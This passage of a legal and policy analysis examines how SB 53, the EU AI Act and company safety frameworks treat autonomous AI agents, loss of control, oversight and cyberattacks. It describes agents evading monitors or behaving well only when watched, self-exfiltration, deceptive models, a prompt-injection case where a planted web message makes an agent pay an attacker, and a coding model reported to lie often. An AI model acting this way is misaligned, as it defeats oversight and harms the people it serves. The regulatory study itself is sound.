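The clause requires only that the oversight be "human". SB 53 is more specific elsewhere. The loss-of-control clause names the model's "frontier developer or user", and the reporting category for deception names the developer's controls and monitoring. The contrast suggests that oversight by anyone in charge of the agent can count, whether they work for the developer, the customer or a company in between.

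Human involvement can take an attack outside the clause only if the human has some authority over the agent. Suppose a bank's security team spots an agent's attack, fights it for an hour and blocks half of it. The team has intervened in a meaningful way, but it would be absurd if the victim's own defence took the attack outside the clause.

A criminal who runs an agent has that authority in practice. On a literal reading, a hacker who closely directs a billion-dollar cyberattack is supervising the model, so the attack falls outside the clause. The Attorney General could reply that oversight means watching over something to prevent harm, which the hacker isn't doing. One of SB 53's findings supports this reply by referring to catastrophic risks from "malicious uses", including AI-enabled hacking.

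The literal reading is still probably better. A foreman can supervise illegal dumping, and wanting it to happen doesn't make it unsupervised. The weapons clause also applies however closely a person directs the model, so the legislature knew how to cover human-directed misuse. Malicious use still falls under the autonomous-conduct clause when a criminal starts an agent and leaves it to run on its own.

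### Crimes without a criminal mind

Apart from cyberattacks, the clause covers only conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. These crimes mostly depend on a state of mind. In California, murder generally requires an intent to kill or a conscious disregard for human life, and theft generally requires an intent to deprive the owner of the property permanently. A log can show that a model moved money, but it can't directly show what the model intended, or whether it intended anything.

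A developer might argue that the imaginary human should have the same mental state as the model. If models have no intentions, the human would have none either, and no conduct could qualify as theft. This argument should fail because courts avoid readings that leave part of a statute without effect. But ignoring mental state altogether would be too broad, because it would make every mistaken transfer a theft.

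A court could also use the intent of whoever instructed the AI. Criminal law already does something similar when an adult tricks a child into carrying stolen goods out of a shop, by treating the adult as the thief. This works when a criminal uses an AI agent but not when nobody intended the crime, and SB 53's findings mention "malfunctions" as well as malicious uses.

Inferring intent from the model's behaviour is more workable. The test would be what a jury would conclude about the intent of a person who took the same steps with the same information. An agent's logs may contain plenty of evidence, such as a false answer to a question about where the money went. Its written reasoning could also help, although that doesn't always reflect what led to a model's actions.

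Suppose an attacker plants a message on a web page that a company's AI agent will read. If the message falsely says that a supplier has changed its bank account, and the agent pays the attacker, the agent has behaved like a deceived employee. The attacker has committed theft, but a human employee who made the same payment would not have. If the message instead tells the agent to empty the company's account and delete the records, the agent may obey that too, but a human employee who did so would have a hard time claiming innocence.

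The list of crimes can also mean different things in the three states, because the clause doesn't specify whose criminal law applies. Recklessly causing physical injury is assault in New York, but recklessness isn't enough in California. Illinois uses "assault" for putting someone in fear of being struck and calls the blow battery, which isn't on the list. An unsupervised agent that recklessly injured 60 people at a chemical plant might therefore meet New York's version of the clause but not California's. An Illinois court would probably have to give "assault" its everyday meaning for the word to have much effect.

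Most of this problem doesn't arise for cyberattacks, because the clause doesn't compare them with a human crime. But the word "attack" still suggests some hostile purpose. If an agent wiped a hospital's database while trying to tidy it, the result would be a disaster, but few people would call the incident a cyberattack. The term would fit better if the agent had stolen an administrator's password to get in.

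### The supervisor in name only

Critics worry that a company can satisfy tests like this one just by giving someone a title and a way to approve the system's outputs. The Greenlining Institute raised this problem in its *Greenlining Comment to the CPPA Re Rulemaking* (2025), while California was writing its privacy rules. It pointed out that harm still occurs when licensed appraisers sign off on automated home valuations and when loan officers approve applications at interest rates an algorithm has set, even though a human is involved each time.

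Developers will be the first to judge whether an incident meets the states' definition, and New York City's law on automated hiring tools gives some reason for concern about this. That law let employers decide for themselves whether their tools met its definition. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025) cited a study of 391 employers that found the required notices for only 3 percent and bias audits for 5 percent. The figures show how little the public learns when companies make that judgement privately, though they don't measure evasion, because some employers may not have used such tools at all.

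The incentives differ in one respect, because an agent's supervisor usually works for the developer's customer. A customer that isn't itself a frontier developer has no duties under the state laws, so it gains nothing under them by appointing a fake supervisor. But once the developer learns of a disaster, it has an incentive to believe that the person who approved the agent's actions was paying attention.

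If courts read "meaningful" as data regulators do, a supervisor who never looks won't count. A supervisor who reads the first hundred requests carefully but has stopped reading by the three-hundredth is a harder case. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* criticises SB 53 for not addressing automation bias and operational fatigue. Since the clause is about particular conduct, the supervisor's attention during the harmful steps should matter more than their attention earlier in the day.

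The loss-of-control clause contains no condition about oversight, so the usual reply to the objection is that the clause may still apply. That reply works only for agents that evade the people in charge. It doesn't cover an agent that openly asks for permission, receives it from someone who isn't reading the requests, and does exactly what it proposed.

The reach of the loss-of-control clause also depends on how broadly courts read "evading". In ordinary English, the word suggests getting past a barrier, for example by resisting a shutdown or using a forbidden password. If it also covers an agent that exceeds its instructions, the clause could fill many of the gaps in the autonomous-conduct clause.

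### One attack, four kinds of supervision

In a hypothetical case, a criminal group subscribes to a frontier model under a false name and builds an agent with it. Over six hours, the agent issues 900 commands, breaks into a company that handles billing for 300 hospitals, and destroys its databases and backups, causing $1.5 billion in property damage. This is a cyberattack by any sensible definition, and the intent problem doesn't arise because the group wanted the attack and the agent followed its instructions.

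| Supervision | What the group does | Autonomous-conduct clause applies? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Lets the agent choose its own targets and learns of the attack afterwards | Yes |
| Approval at the start | Reads a one-page plan that names the target, approves it and logs off | Probably |
| Clicking through | Approves all 900 commands, usually within two seconds, without reading them | Probably |
| Live review | Reads the commands, rejects 60 and twice changes the agent's approach | Probably not |

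Approval at the start is the hardest of the four cases to decide. The developer would argue that a human made the most important decisions, choosing the victim and the goal, and could have changed the plan before anything happened. The ICO's guidance on timing partly supports this argument. The state would answer that the agent chose all 900 commands and that nobody was there to stop it for six hours. The state has the stronger argument, because supervision normally means being present for the work. A plan that set out the main commands in advance would help the developer a lot.

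If a member of the group clicks through the approvals without reviewing or analysing anything, the arrangement would fail California's test for human involvement in automated decisions. The developer's best argument is that this person had 900 chances to stop the attack.

The developer may find it hard to tell live review from clicking through, since the group's software could send back similar approvals in both cases. Timing would help, because the developer can see how soon after each proposed command the next message arrived, and nobody could have spent longer than that reading the command. The 900 commands came 24 seconds apart on average.

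Live review doesn't reduce the harm to the hospitals, and the attack may even work better with an expert guiding it. Yet the review probably takes the attack outside the autonomous-conduct clause. The loss-of-control clause doesn't apply either, because the agent obeyed its user. The group evaded the developer's safeguards by lying about who it was, but that clause requires the model to do the evading.

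The result changes if the user is a security firm with permission to test one client's network, and the agent moves on to the billing company's network on its own. With no supervision, or with approval only at the start, the agent has gone beyond the limits its user set, and the loss-of-control clause could apply alongside the autonomous-conduct clause. If an employee clicks through every request, including the one to enter that network, the developer can argue that the agent had permission and didn't evade anyone. Coverage would then depend on a court finding that the employee's 900 approvals weren't meaningful.

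## How EU authorities have read and used the autonomy criterion

The European Commission has said that a model's autonomy could decide whether the Commission designates it as a systemic-risk model. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the Commission has designated any model on this or any other ground in Annex XIII. Autonomy has mattered more for models already above the compute threshold, because it affects what their providers must test and guard against.

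### "Can be decisive"

In an answer about agents on its AI Act Service Desk, a help service, the European Commission wrote that factors like a model's level of autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation, and cited point (e) of Annex XIII. The answer isn't legally binding. It has no date, but it probably predates the July 2026 amendments to the Act, because the same page still describes them as a proposal.

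Annex XIII gives autonomy no particular weight, but the Commission evidently thinks it could decide a close case. Autonomy alone still wouldn't meet the Act's requirement that a model be equivalent to the leading ones.

The answer treats autonomy as a separate factor, as Recital 111 does, while point (e), read literally, makes it part of a model's test results. The answer also refers to "tool use", where the annex refers to the tools a model "has access to". Tool use can mean how well a model handles tools, which testers can measure, while access depends on the product built around the model. If the Commission chose "tool use" deliberately, it has partly avoided the difficulty of judging a model by tools that vary between products, but the phrase may just be shorthand.

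In its answer, the Commission gives no test, score or example that a company could use to judge how much autonomy is too much. It calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary", partly because people understand the term differently.

### Models below the compute threshold

In July 2025, the Commission published guidelines on which models and companies the general-purpose rules cover. According to the European Commission's summary, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This test is only an indication, and how general the model actually is can change the result either way. The test does not include autonomy. A model that could run a warehouse alone for a month but do nothing else would probably not count as general-purpose, and the Commission can designate only general-purpose models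 as having systemic risk.

The Act's duty to notify the Commission seems to cover highly capable models below the 10^25 threshold too. But according to the Service Desk's answers, the Commission doesn't expect providers of models below the threshold to notify it or follow the safety and security rules unless it has designated their model.

In practice, the systemic-risk rules apply to a smaller model only once the Commission designates it. The company in the earlier example, which trained a strong agent using 4 × 10^24 operations, did what the Commission expects by not notifying it.

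A provider that contests the status of a model above the threshold must comply in the meantime, and its duties end only if the Commission accepts its argument. Safety measures generally don't support that argument, because the Commission regards them as ways to manage a systemic risk that the model still presents. By that logic, making an agent ask permission before every payment would do little to help the provider's case.

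### New versions and modified models

Developers often make a model more autonomous after its first release. The European Commission treats all versions that the same provider derives from one large pre-training run (the long first stage of training) as a single model. It chose this rule for legal certainty, acknowledging that there is not yet a good way to distinguish a minor change from one that creates a new model.

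Under this rule, training a model for agentic work can bring it over the compute threshold. Suppose a provider spends 7 × 10^24 operations on pre-training and releases the model as a chatbot. Over the next year, it spends another 4 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning that teaches the model to complete long tasks on its own. The total is now 1.1 × 10^25, so the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. This presumption is based on the amount of compute, and would also apply if the provider had spent the same amount training the model in any other skill.

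The rule can also delay the duties. Models already on the market before August 2025 get extra time to comply, and the Commission acknowledges that this may still cover a "release" made now. A much more autonomous version released in late 2026 could therefore get the extra time if a model from the same pre-training run was on the market by, say, spring 2025. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a release qualifies, because companies don't always reveal which run it comes from.

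The Commission regards a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the cutoff is 10^25. If the original is a systemic-risk model and the company can't find out or estimate its training compute, the cutoff is a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

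A company that uses 10^23 operations of extra training to turn a chatbot into a capable agent is far below either compute threshold, and one that only adds tools and a memory uses no training compute. The broader test of a significant change in capabilities or risk could still cover the extra training. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the compute criterion at present and has kept open the option of changing its approach.

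### Autonomy in the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, covers autonomy in much more detail. Signing it is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of systemic-risk models.

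Under that chapter, a provider must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A provider must assess this risk before anyone has been harmed, and whether or not a person would supervise the model.

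To assess these risks, the provider considers the model's capabilities, its propensities and the conditions in which it will operate. Capabilities are what the model can do, and propensities are what it tends to do, such as resisting changes to its goals or colluding with other AI systems. The conditions include the model's tools and its users. In its answer on agents, the European Commission gives seven provisions of the chapter as examples of where autonomy and agentic use come in:

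| Provision | Subject |
|---|---|
| Appendix 1.3.1, point 5 | The capability to operate autonomously |
| Appendix 1.3.1, point 7 | The capability to plan or strategise over long periods |
| Appendix 1.3.3, point 1 | Access to tools, computing power or physical systems |
| Appendix 1.3.3, point 4 | The level of human oversight |
| Appendix 1.3.3, point 12 | Interaction with other AI models and systems |
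| Appendix 3.2, second paragraph | Tests that match how people will realistically use or misuse the model |
| Measure 5.1, point 7 | Safety techniques for groups of interacting agents, such as ways to identify each one |

The Code covers what a model can do alone in one appendix and how closely people oversee it in another. Annex XIII uses the single phrase "level of autonomy", which may cover both or only what the model can do alone.

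Tests of agents often underestimate what a model can do, because a model that fails a task with a bare text prompt may succeed once it has a browser, a command line and a few more attempts. Appendix 3.2 of the Code therefore requires providers to test with tools and surrounding software like those the model will have in use, and to match the efforts of realistic attackers where misuse is the concern.

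Suppose two providers each have a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations. One model only answers questions about chemistry and history, while the other runs software projects for days. Both providers have the same duties under Article 55, but the second must do much more work to meet them. It must test its model on long tasks with realistic tools, consider what happens when customers stop monitoring it, and plan for interactions between agents. If the second provider turned off the agent features, much of this work might become unnecessary, but its model would still be classified as a systemic-risk model.

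The chapter doesn't set a minimum level of supervision. Each provider defines and must justify its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a provider could conclude that its agents may safely work unsupervised. The Code also uses "oversight" to mean a role in the company's management of systemic risk, rather than supervision of an agent. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must allocate responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Someone can hold the oversight role without ever looking at what an agent is doing.

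Autonomy also affects incident reporting. The Commission takes the Act's duty to report serious incidents to cover serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own parameters out of the provider's control. On this reading, the provider of a systemic-risk model would have to report a successful self-exfiltration even if nobody was hurt. The provider of a model below the threshold would have no such duty unless the Commission had designated the model as posing systemic risk.

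### The criteria the Commission put off

Early in 2026, the Commission seems to have postponed using its power to make Annex XIII more precise. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note, seen by the news service MLex, that sorted the Commission's planned legal acts into priorities and "de-prioritised" items. A procedural act for enforcing the general-purpose rules came first, and a review of the compute threshold was also a priority. The de-prioritised items included the systemic-risk criteria, energy reporting and codes of practice.

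The "systemic-risk criteria" are presumably those in Annex XIII. It was unclear in February whether the Commission had ruled out acting on the lower items in 2026. Their low priority isn't evidence that officials consider autonomy unimportant. Officials needed enforcement procedures before August, and a threshold that covers too many models would create work immediately, whereas vague criteria cause problems only when someone tries to apply them.

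Neither the review nor the criteria had led to a change in the law by late July, and a change would now take months. The Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act of this kind, and either can extend that period by another three. If the Commission adopted new criteria on 5 December 2026, they would normally enter into force in March 2027 at the earliest, unless both institutions said sooner that they wouldn't object.

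### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (8 July 2026), the first major revision of the AI Act, does not change Articles 51 and 52 or Annex XIII. It restates the Commission's power to change the threshold and the criteria by delegated act. That power runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

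The Omnibus adds the term "Agentic AI" to the Act in a new Annex XIV, which lists codes for describing the AI systems a testing body is competent to assess. Agentic AI appears under "other emerging AI technologies" that no other code covers. This is slightly odd, because most agents contain a general-purpose model and systems based on such models have their own code. The annex doesn't define the term or affect which models present systemic risk.

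The postponement of Article 14 matters more for autonomous systems, because that article is the Act's most direct rule about supervising them. It requires human oversight suited to a high-risk system's level of autonomy and was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed it to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

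The AI Office also gains exclusive supervision of many systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, made the underlying model. If a model provider sells its own agent, the Office can usually examine both the model and the software that gives it tools and permissions. A start-up that builds an agent on another company's model generally remains under national supervision, so different authorities may examine the model and the software, although the agent's autonomy depends on both.

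The Omnibus also slightly changed the Code's legal position by removing the Commission's power to give a code general validity through an implementing act. The Commission must still assess whether codes are adequate and publish the result. According to the recitals, codes have "limited legal effect" and don't create a presumption that a provider complies with the Act. The Code's provisions on autonomy therefore remain one accepted way to meet the Act's duties.

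### No known designation

As of early December 2026, the European Commission doesn't appear to have published the list of systemic-risk models it must publish, or any decision to designate a model under Annex XIII. An unpublished decision could still exist, because the Commission may withhold confidential business information, or a case could be in progress.

Claims that the Commission has "designated" a famous model need checking, because a model trained with more than 10^25 operations becomes a systemic-risk model without any such decision. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the Commission has designated ChatGPT, but as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. That status depends on the number of users, not on how independently the model acts.

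The Commission has probably not designated any models because it hasn't needed to. The leading developers' largest models are well above the compute threshold, so the strictest rules can apply to the best-known agents without designation. Designation would matter only for a smaller model that performed unusually well. The Commission would then have to defend criteria it has chosen not to clarify, and it would be taking on a harder case than it needs to while its enforcement powers are new.

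### Who would test the models

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit using these powers had 36 people in July 2026. A New York Times report that Uuk summarised in October put the AI Office's safety unit at about 40 people and described its technical expertise as still developing. The two figures probably refer to the same unit, and neither is the size of the whole AI Office.

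A few dozen people can review documents from a small number of large providers, but designating a model for its autonomy would take more specialised work. The same staff would have to run the model through long tasks, repeat the runs with different tools, and test several leading models the same way for comparison. They would also have to expect the provider to challenge every choice in court.

The Commission has sought some help with this. One lot in its call for tenders on technical assistance for AI safety covered evaluating the safety and security of agents. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council added a requirement to give the office adequate resources, but they made it subject to the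 normal budget procedure, so the requirement doesn't guarantee any particular number of staff.

The AI Office may also lack a clear right to test a smaller model before designating it. Article 92 allows the office to evaluate a model to check whether its provider is complying with the Act, if the provider's documents aren't sufficient, or to investigate systemic risks from models that already have systemic-risk status. Neither purpose obviously covers testing whether a model should get that status. The office could argue that it is checking whether the provider should have notified the Commission, but the Commission has told providers below the threshold that it doesn't expect them to notify it. The office could still test a publicly available product like any other customer, or ask the provider to cooperate.

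So far, the office has concentrated on models already within the rules. On 24 August, it sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, reports that those with systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

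The office is also following developments that bear on autonomy. On 16 November, it presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society. Complainants, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models could use new channels to alert the office to an unusually autonomous model that it hasn't tested. The scientific panel, which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh now chairs, could do the same with a qualified alert, and the reasons in the alert would give the Commission some evidence to start from.

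## How developers' published frameworks apply the autonomy clauses

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish their frameworks. These are the best public evidence of how companies interpret the autonomous-conduct clause, though courts may interpret it differently. Companies generally test whether a model could escape human control and pay much less attention to whether anyone would be supervising it. Because a company commits a violation if it breaks its own framework, vague wording may reflect legal caution more than the company's view of the statute.

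### The clause in the companies' own words

OpenAI comes closest to repeating the clause. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both its SB 53 framework and its public summary under the EU's Code of Practice. It defines loss of control as the Code does, but adds two items from California's definition: a model evading the control of its developer or user, and "autonomous conduct" that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

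OpenAI has replaced the statute's phrase "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" with "autonomous", which it doesn't define. The California Legislature dropped the similar word "autonomously" from SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI's change could matter for an agent whose supervisor approves every action without reading it. The statute probably covers that agent because the approvals aren't meaningful, but OpenAI could argue that an agent that keeps asking for permission isn't autonomous.

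OpenAI also treats autonomous crime as a form of loss of control, while the state laws have separate clauses for the two. OpenAI's definition may therefore not cover an agent that steals unsupervised on a criminal's orders, because nobody has lost the ability to direct it.

OpenAI's wording on cyberattacks is broader than the statute's, because it covers helping people carry out large attacks as well as attacks by an unsupervised model. Its description of severe harm mentions more than 50 "fatalities" and leaves out serious injuries, which the statute counts. The omission is probably loose drafting, since OpenAI presents the figure as one example.

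xAI used to refer directly to the statute. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the company stated that it complied with SB 53 and covered catastrophic risk as the law defines it. The introduction to the current version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), has no such statement and takes its terms from the EU Code. For cyberattacks, xAI focuses on models that cause serious disruption "in concert with human actors". This is nearly the opposite of the state clause, which generally leaves out attacks that a person closely directs. xAI does test its models as agents in cybersecurity tasks, which should reveal something about unsupervised attacks too.

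Google and Meta use their own categories. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) distinguishes "significant" from "severe" harm but gives no casualty or damage figure for either, so it is unclear whether a harm it considers significant but not severe would be catastrophic under SB 53. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* lists outcomes to prevent, such as a cyberattack that causes "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss".

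Anthropic wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for SB 53. In its announcement, Anthropic listed the risks the framework covers as cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, and "AI sabotage and loss of control". The announcement doesn't mention the four crimes or human oversight.

### Testing for escape rather than theft

OpenAI's definition includes the four crimes, but its capability tiers for loss of control don't mention them. The tiers measure how well a model completes long tasks and hides from monitoring. This is a reasonable shortcut, since a model that can do both could commit many kinds of crime, and it is hard to test a model for murder. But an agent doesn't need to hide if nobody is monitoring it. In the earlier example of a $1.2 billion theft, the agent sent forged payment instructions while the only employee involved was at home. A test of its ability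 to evade monitoring might have missed that danger.

Of these companies, Meta describes theft and extortion in the most detail. Its framework lists large-scale harm from fraud, extortion and scams as an outcome. The capabilities that could enable it include laundering money "with minimal human intervention" and running tens of thousands of fake accounts. Meta's scenario can involve many separate victims, so it covers some harm that the states' single-incident requirement excludes. However, Meta includes an outcome only if people couldn't already achieve it at the same scale or cost without general-purpose AI, while SB 53 has no such general condition.

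For loss of control, Meta looks at two failures: losing the ability to evaluate a model before deployment and losing the ability to monitor it in operation. A model might disable its monitors or learn to behave well only when they are active. Meta chose this approach because it doesn't think anyone can foresee all the harms an uncontrolled model might cause. The approach covers cases where the model defeats oversight, but the autonomous-conduct clause also covers cases where a customer never provided any.

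Google has a similar test for "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches this level if it understands its situation and can get around basic oversight so well that Google DeepMind can't rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. Google's two higher levels are about AI research. A model reaches the first when people have used it to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates, and the second when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Because these two levels measure autonomy only in AI research, a model below both could still be capable of other harmful tasks, such as robbing a bank.

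xAI tests for deception and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and runs agents in controlled environments. xAI calls the exact scenarios for loss of control "speculative and difficult to precisely specify".

### What happens at each threshold

OpenAI defines three tiers for loss of control. A Tier 1 model reliably completes complex tasks but isn't close to a human expert, and it deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted tests. A Tier 2 model matches an expert on long tasks and can reliably avoid detection, even by a monitor that reads its written reasoning. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is so stealthy that monitoring can't rule out that it is evading control.

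Each tier combines independence with deception, so a model that can work alone for weeks but is bad at hiding doesn't fit any of them well. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory except where they concern AI self-improvement. Its highest tier for cyberattacks is closer to the statute. A model reaches that tier if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems "without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal.

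OpenAI estimates how much risk would remain after its safeguards and doesn't deploy the model if it considers that risk unacceptable. Reaching a tier doesn't trigger any fixed safeguard.

Google attaches more specific steps to its levels. When a model reaches the stealth level, the company periodically assesses the risk that the model will act against its developers' intentions. If the remaining risk is too high, it adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning. At the research levels, Google also requires a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable) and recommends stronger protection for the model's weights. But it can accept a model at the stealth level without showing that the safeguards are enough if it judges the model very unlikely to have the relevant harmful tendencies.

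Meta gives some actual numbers for cyberattacks. Its testers first give a model simple hacking challenges, without guidance, and calculate "pass@10", the chance that it succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If the result is below 75 percent in every category, Meta rates the cyber risk "moderate or lower". Assuming that each attempt has the same independent chance of success, *p*, the threshold is where

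1 − (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.75,

which gives a *p* of about 0.13. A model that solves such a challenge about one time in eight therefore has to take harder tests. In one example of a high-risk result, the model breaks into a realistic corporate network from start to finish, in at least one of ten attempts, without setting off an alarm.

Meta deploys a high-risk model only with safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate. For a "critical" model, it also restricts further development. These cyber tests are useful evidence about the autonomous-conduct clause because the model must work without human guidance, but success doesn't prove that a real attack would cause $1 billion in damage.

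xAI promised quantitative thresholds in its 2025 framework. The 2026 version's sections on loss of control and on accepting risk contain none, and refer to "risk tiers" without describing them. xAI proceeds with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and it may limit some features to trusted users. The Future of Life Institute concluded in its July industry review, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), that company frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-makers.

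### Models that only employees use

OpenAI applies its process to internal models only "in some cases", and only for risks that result from circumventing oversight. This scope is narrower than SB 53's duty on internal use and excludes agents that nobody oversees.

Google requires an internal governance body to approve any "high-risk internal deployment" of a model that has reached the stealth level or one of the research levels. Examples include using the model to build security infrastructure or automate AI research. Google DeepMind considers its background checks and access restrictions sufficient to address deliberate misuse by employees.

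Meta considers loss of control about as likely inside the company as after release. It regularly assesses internal use and gives the authorities a summary "as appropriate", which is looser than SB 53's normal requirement of quarterly summaries.

| Company | Use of the statutory wording | Main tests for loss of control | What follows | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Announcement names loss of control but not the four crimes | Capability tiers for sabotage and loss of control | Announcement refers to mitigations without listing them | Not mentioned in the announcement |
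| OpenAI | Repeats the crimes; replaces the oversight phrase with "autonomous" | Long tasks, deception, evading monitors | No deployment if the remaining risk is unacceptable | "In some cases" |
| Google DeepMind | Uses its own terms | Stealth, situational awareness, automating AI research | Risk assessments; a safety case at the research levels | Approval for high-risk uses at the set levels |
| Meta | Uses its own terms | Evading tests and monitors, automating AI research | Safeguards before deployment or further development | Regular assessments; summaries "as appropriate" |
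| xAI | Introduction uses the EU Code's terms | Deception, sycophancy, agents in controlled environments | Proceeds only if it judges the risks acceptable | General rule covers "use" of a model |

### One document for the law and another for the company

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a voluntary policy alongside the framework they publish to comply with the law. Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as voluntary and has said that the policy may go beyond the law or differ from it. OpenAI has kept its older Preparedness Framework, which may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on how much compute a model used.

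SB 53 makes only a company's legal framework binding. If the company promises to limit its agents' autonomy only in a voluntary policy, the Attorney General would probably have to show that the promise was a misleading statement.

In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher calls Anthropic's legal framework much thinner than its voluntary one, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks AI companies' safety promises. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its voluntary commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. It had earlier praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies couldn't abandon such commitments "quietly". Anthropic published the change, but SB 53 probably gave the state no way to object, because the commitment was in the voluntary policy.

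Gallagher also quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, on the "enormous amount of pressure" it created to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. The pressure is probably harder to resist for autonomy than for capabilities with an agreed test, because a company has more room to argue that its model is still below the threshold.

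The best argument for letting companies write their own standards is that the technology changes too fast for legislators to write good ones. Gallagher attributes this view to the policy writer Dean Ball. OpenAI's exploratory tiers give it some support, since a definition of autonomy written into law now might soon be out of date. But the argument leaves open who should check whether a company has applied its own definition honestly.

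### GPT-5.3-Codex and "long-range autonomy"

OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, shows how much can depend on such a definition. The model was the first that OpenAI classified as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. OpenAI wrote in the report's introduction that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard.

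The standard came from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In its defence, OpenAI said that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also had "long-range autonomy". It added that it had no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous.

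Even on OpenAI's reading, its position is weak. If a safeguard depends on a capability that the company can't measure, the company has to decide whether to apply the safeguard without knowing whether the model has the capability. In its newer Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. The same caution would have favoured applying the safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex.

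The report's conclusion also doesn't settle whether the model posed a catastrophic risk under SB 53. The "High" rating is evidence that the model could contribute to a serious cyberattack. Long-range autonomy is also relevant, because a model that gets stuck every half hour needs a person to help, and that person may notice what it is doing. But the statute doesn't require long-range autonomy, so a short attack could meet the definition if it did enough damage and nobody was meaningfully overseeing it. The developer would need to consider how customers were likely to run the model, as well as how long it could work alone.

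Even if the critics are right, it is unclear whether OpenAI broke the law. SB 53 was already in force, but the state would have to show that the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's framework under the statute at the time. OpenAI now uses the Frontier Governance Framework for that purpose, so a similar dispute today would probably depend on that document's more flexible wording.

### Other complaints, and who would decide them

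xAI's dispute also involved an agent, but it came before SB 53 took effect. In August 2025, the company set a limit under which it wouldn't deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. The online post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes the company's explanation that the model was for "agentic coding applications" and that it didn't expect wide use as a general assistant. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with agents, which is the stronger argument. A dishonest chatbot can mislead its user, but a dishonest coding agent can also change files and then lie about it.

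The complaint against Google concerns when a company must test again. In February 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework required new evaluations after a material increase in performance, but a spokesperson first said the older model's evaluations applied. Google later said it had done additional tests. Its April framework requires a full reassessment only if the company also believes the improvement could materially undermine its case that the risks are acceptable. That gives Google more discretion over updates that make a model more autonomous.

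Gallagher reports no action by California over any of these complaints. New York can't yet bring a case because the RAISE Act isn't in force. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Published risk reports help only partly, since companies can redact them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, for example, allows redactions to protect details of its training methods, although the company aims to get outside reviews.

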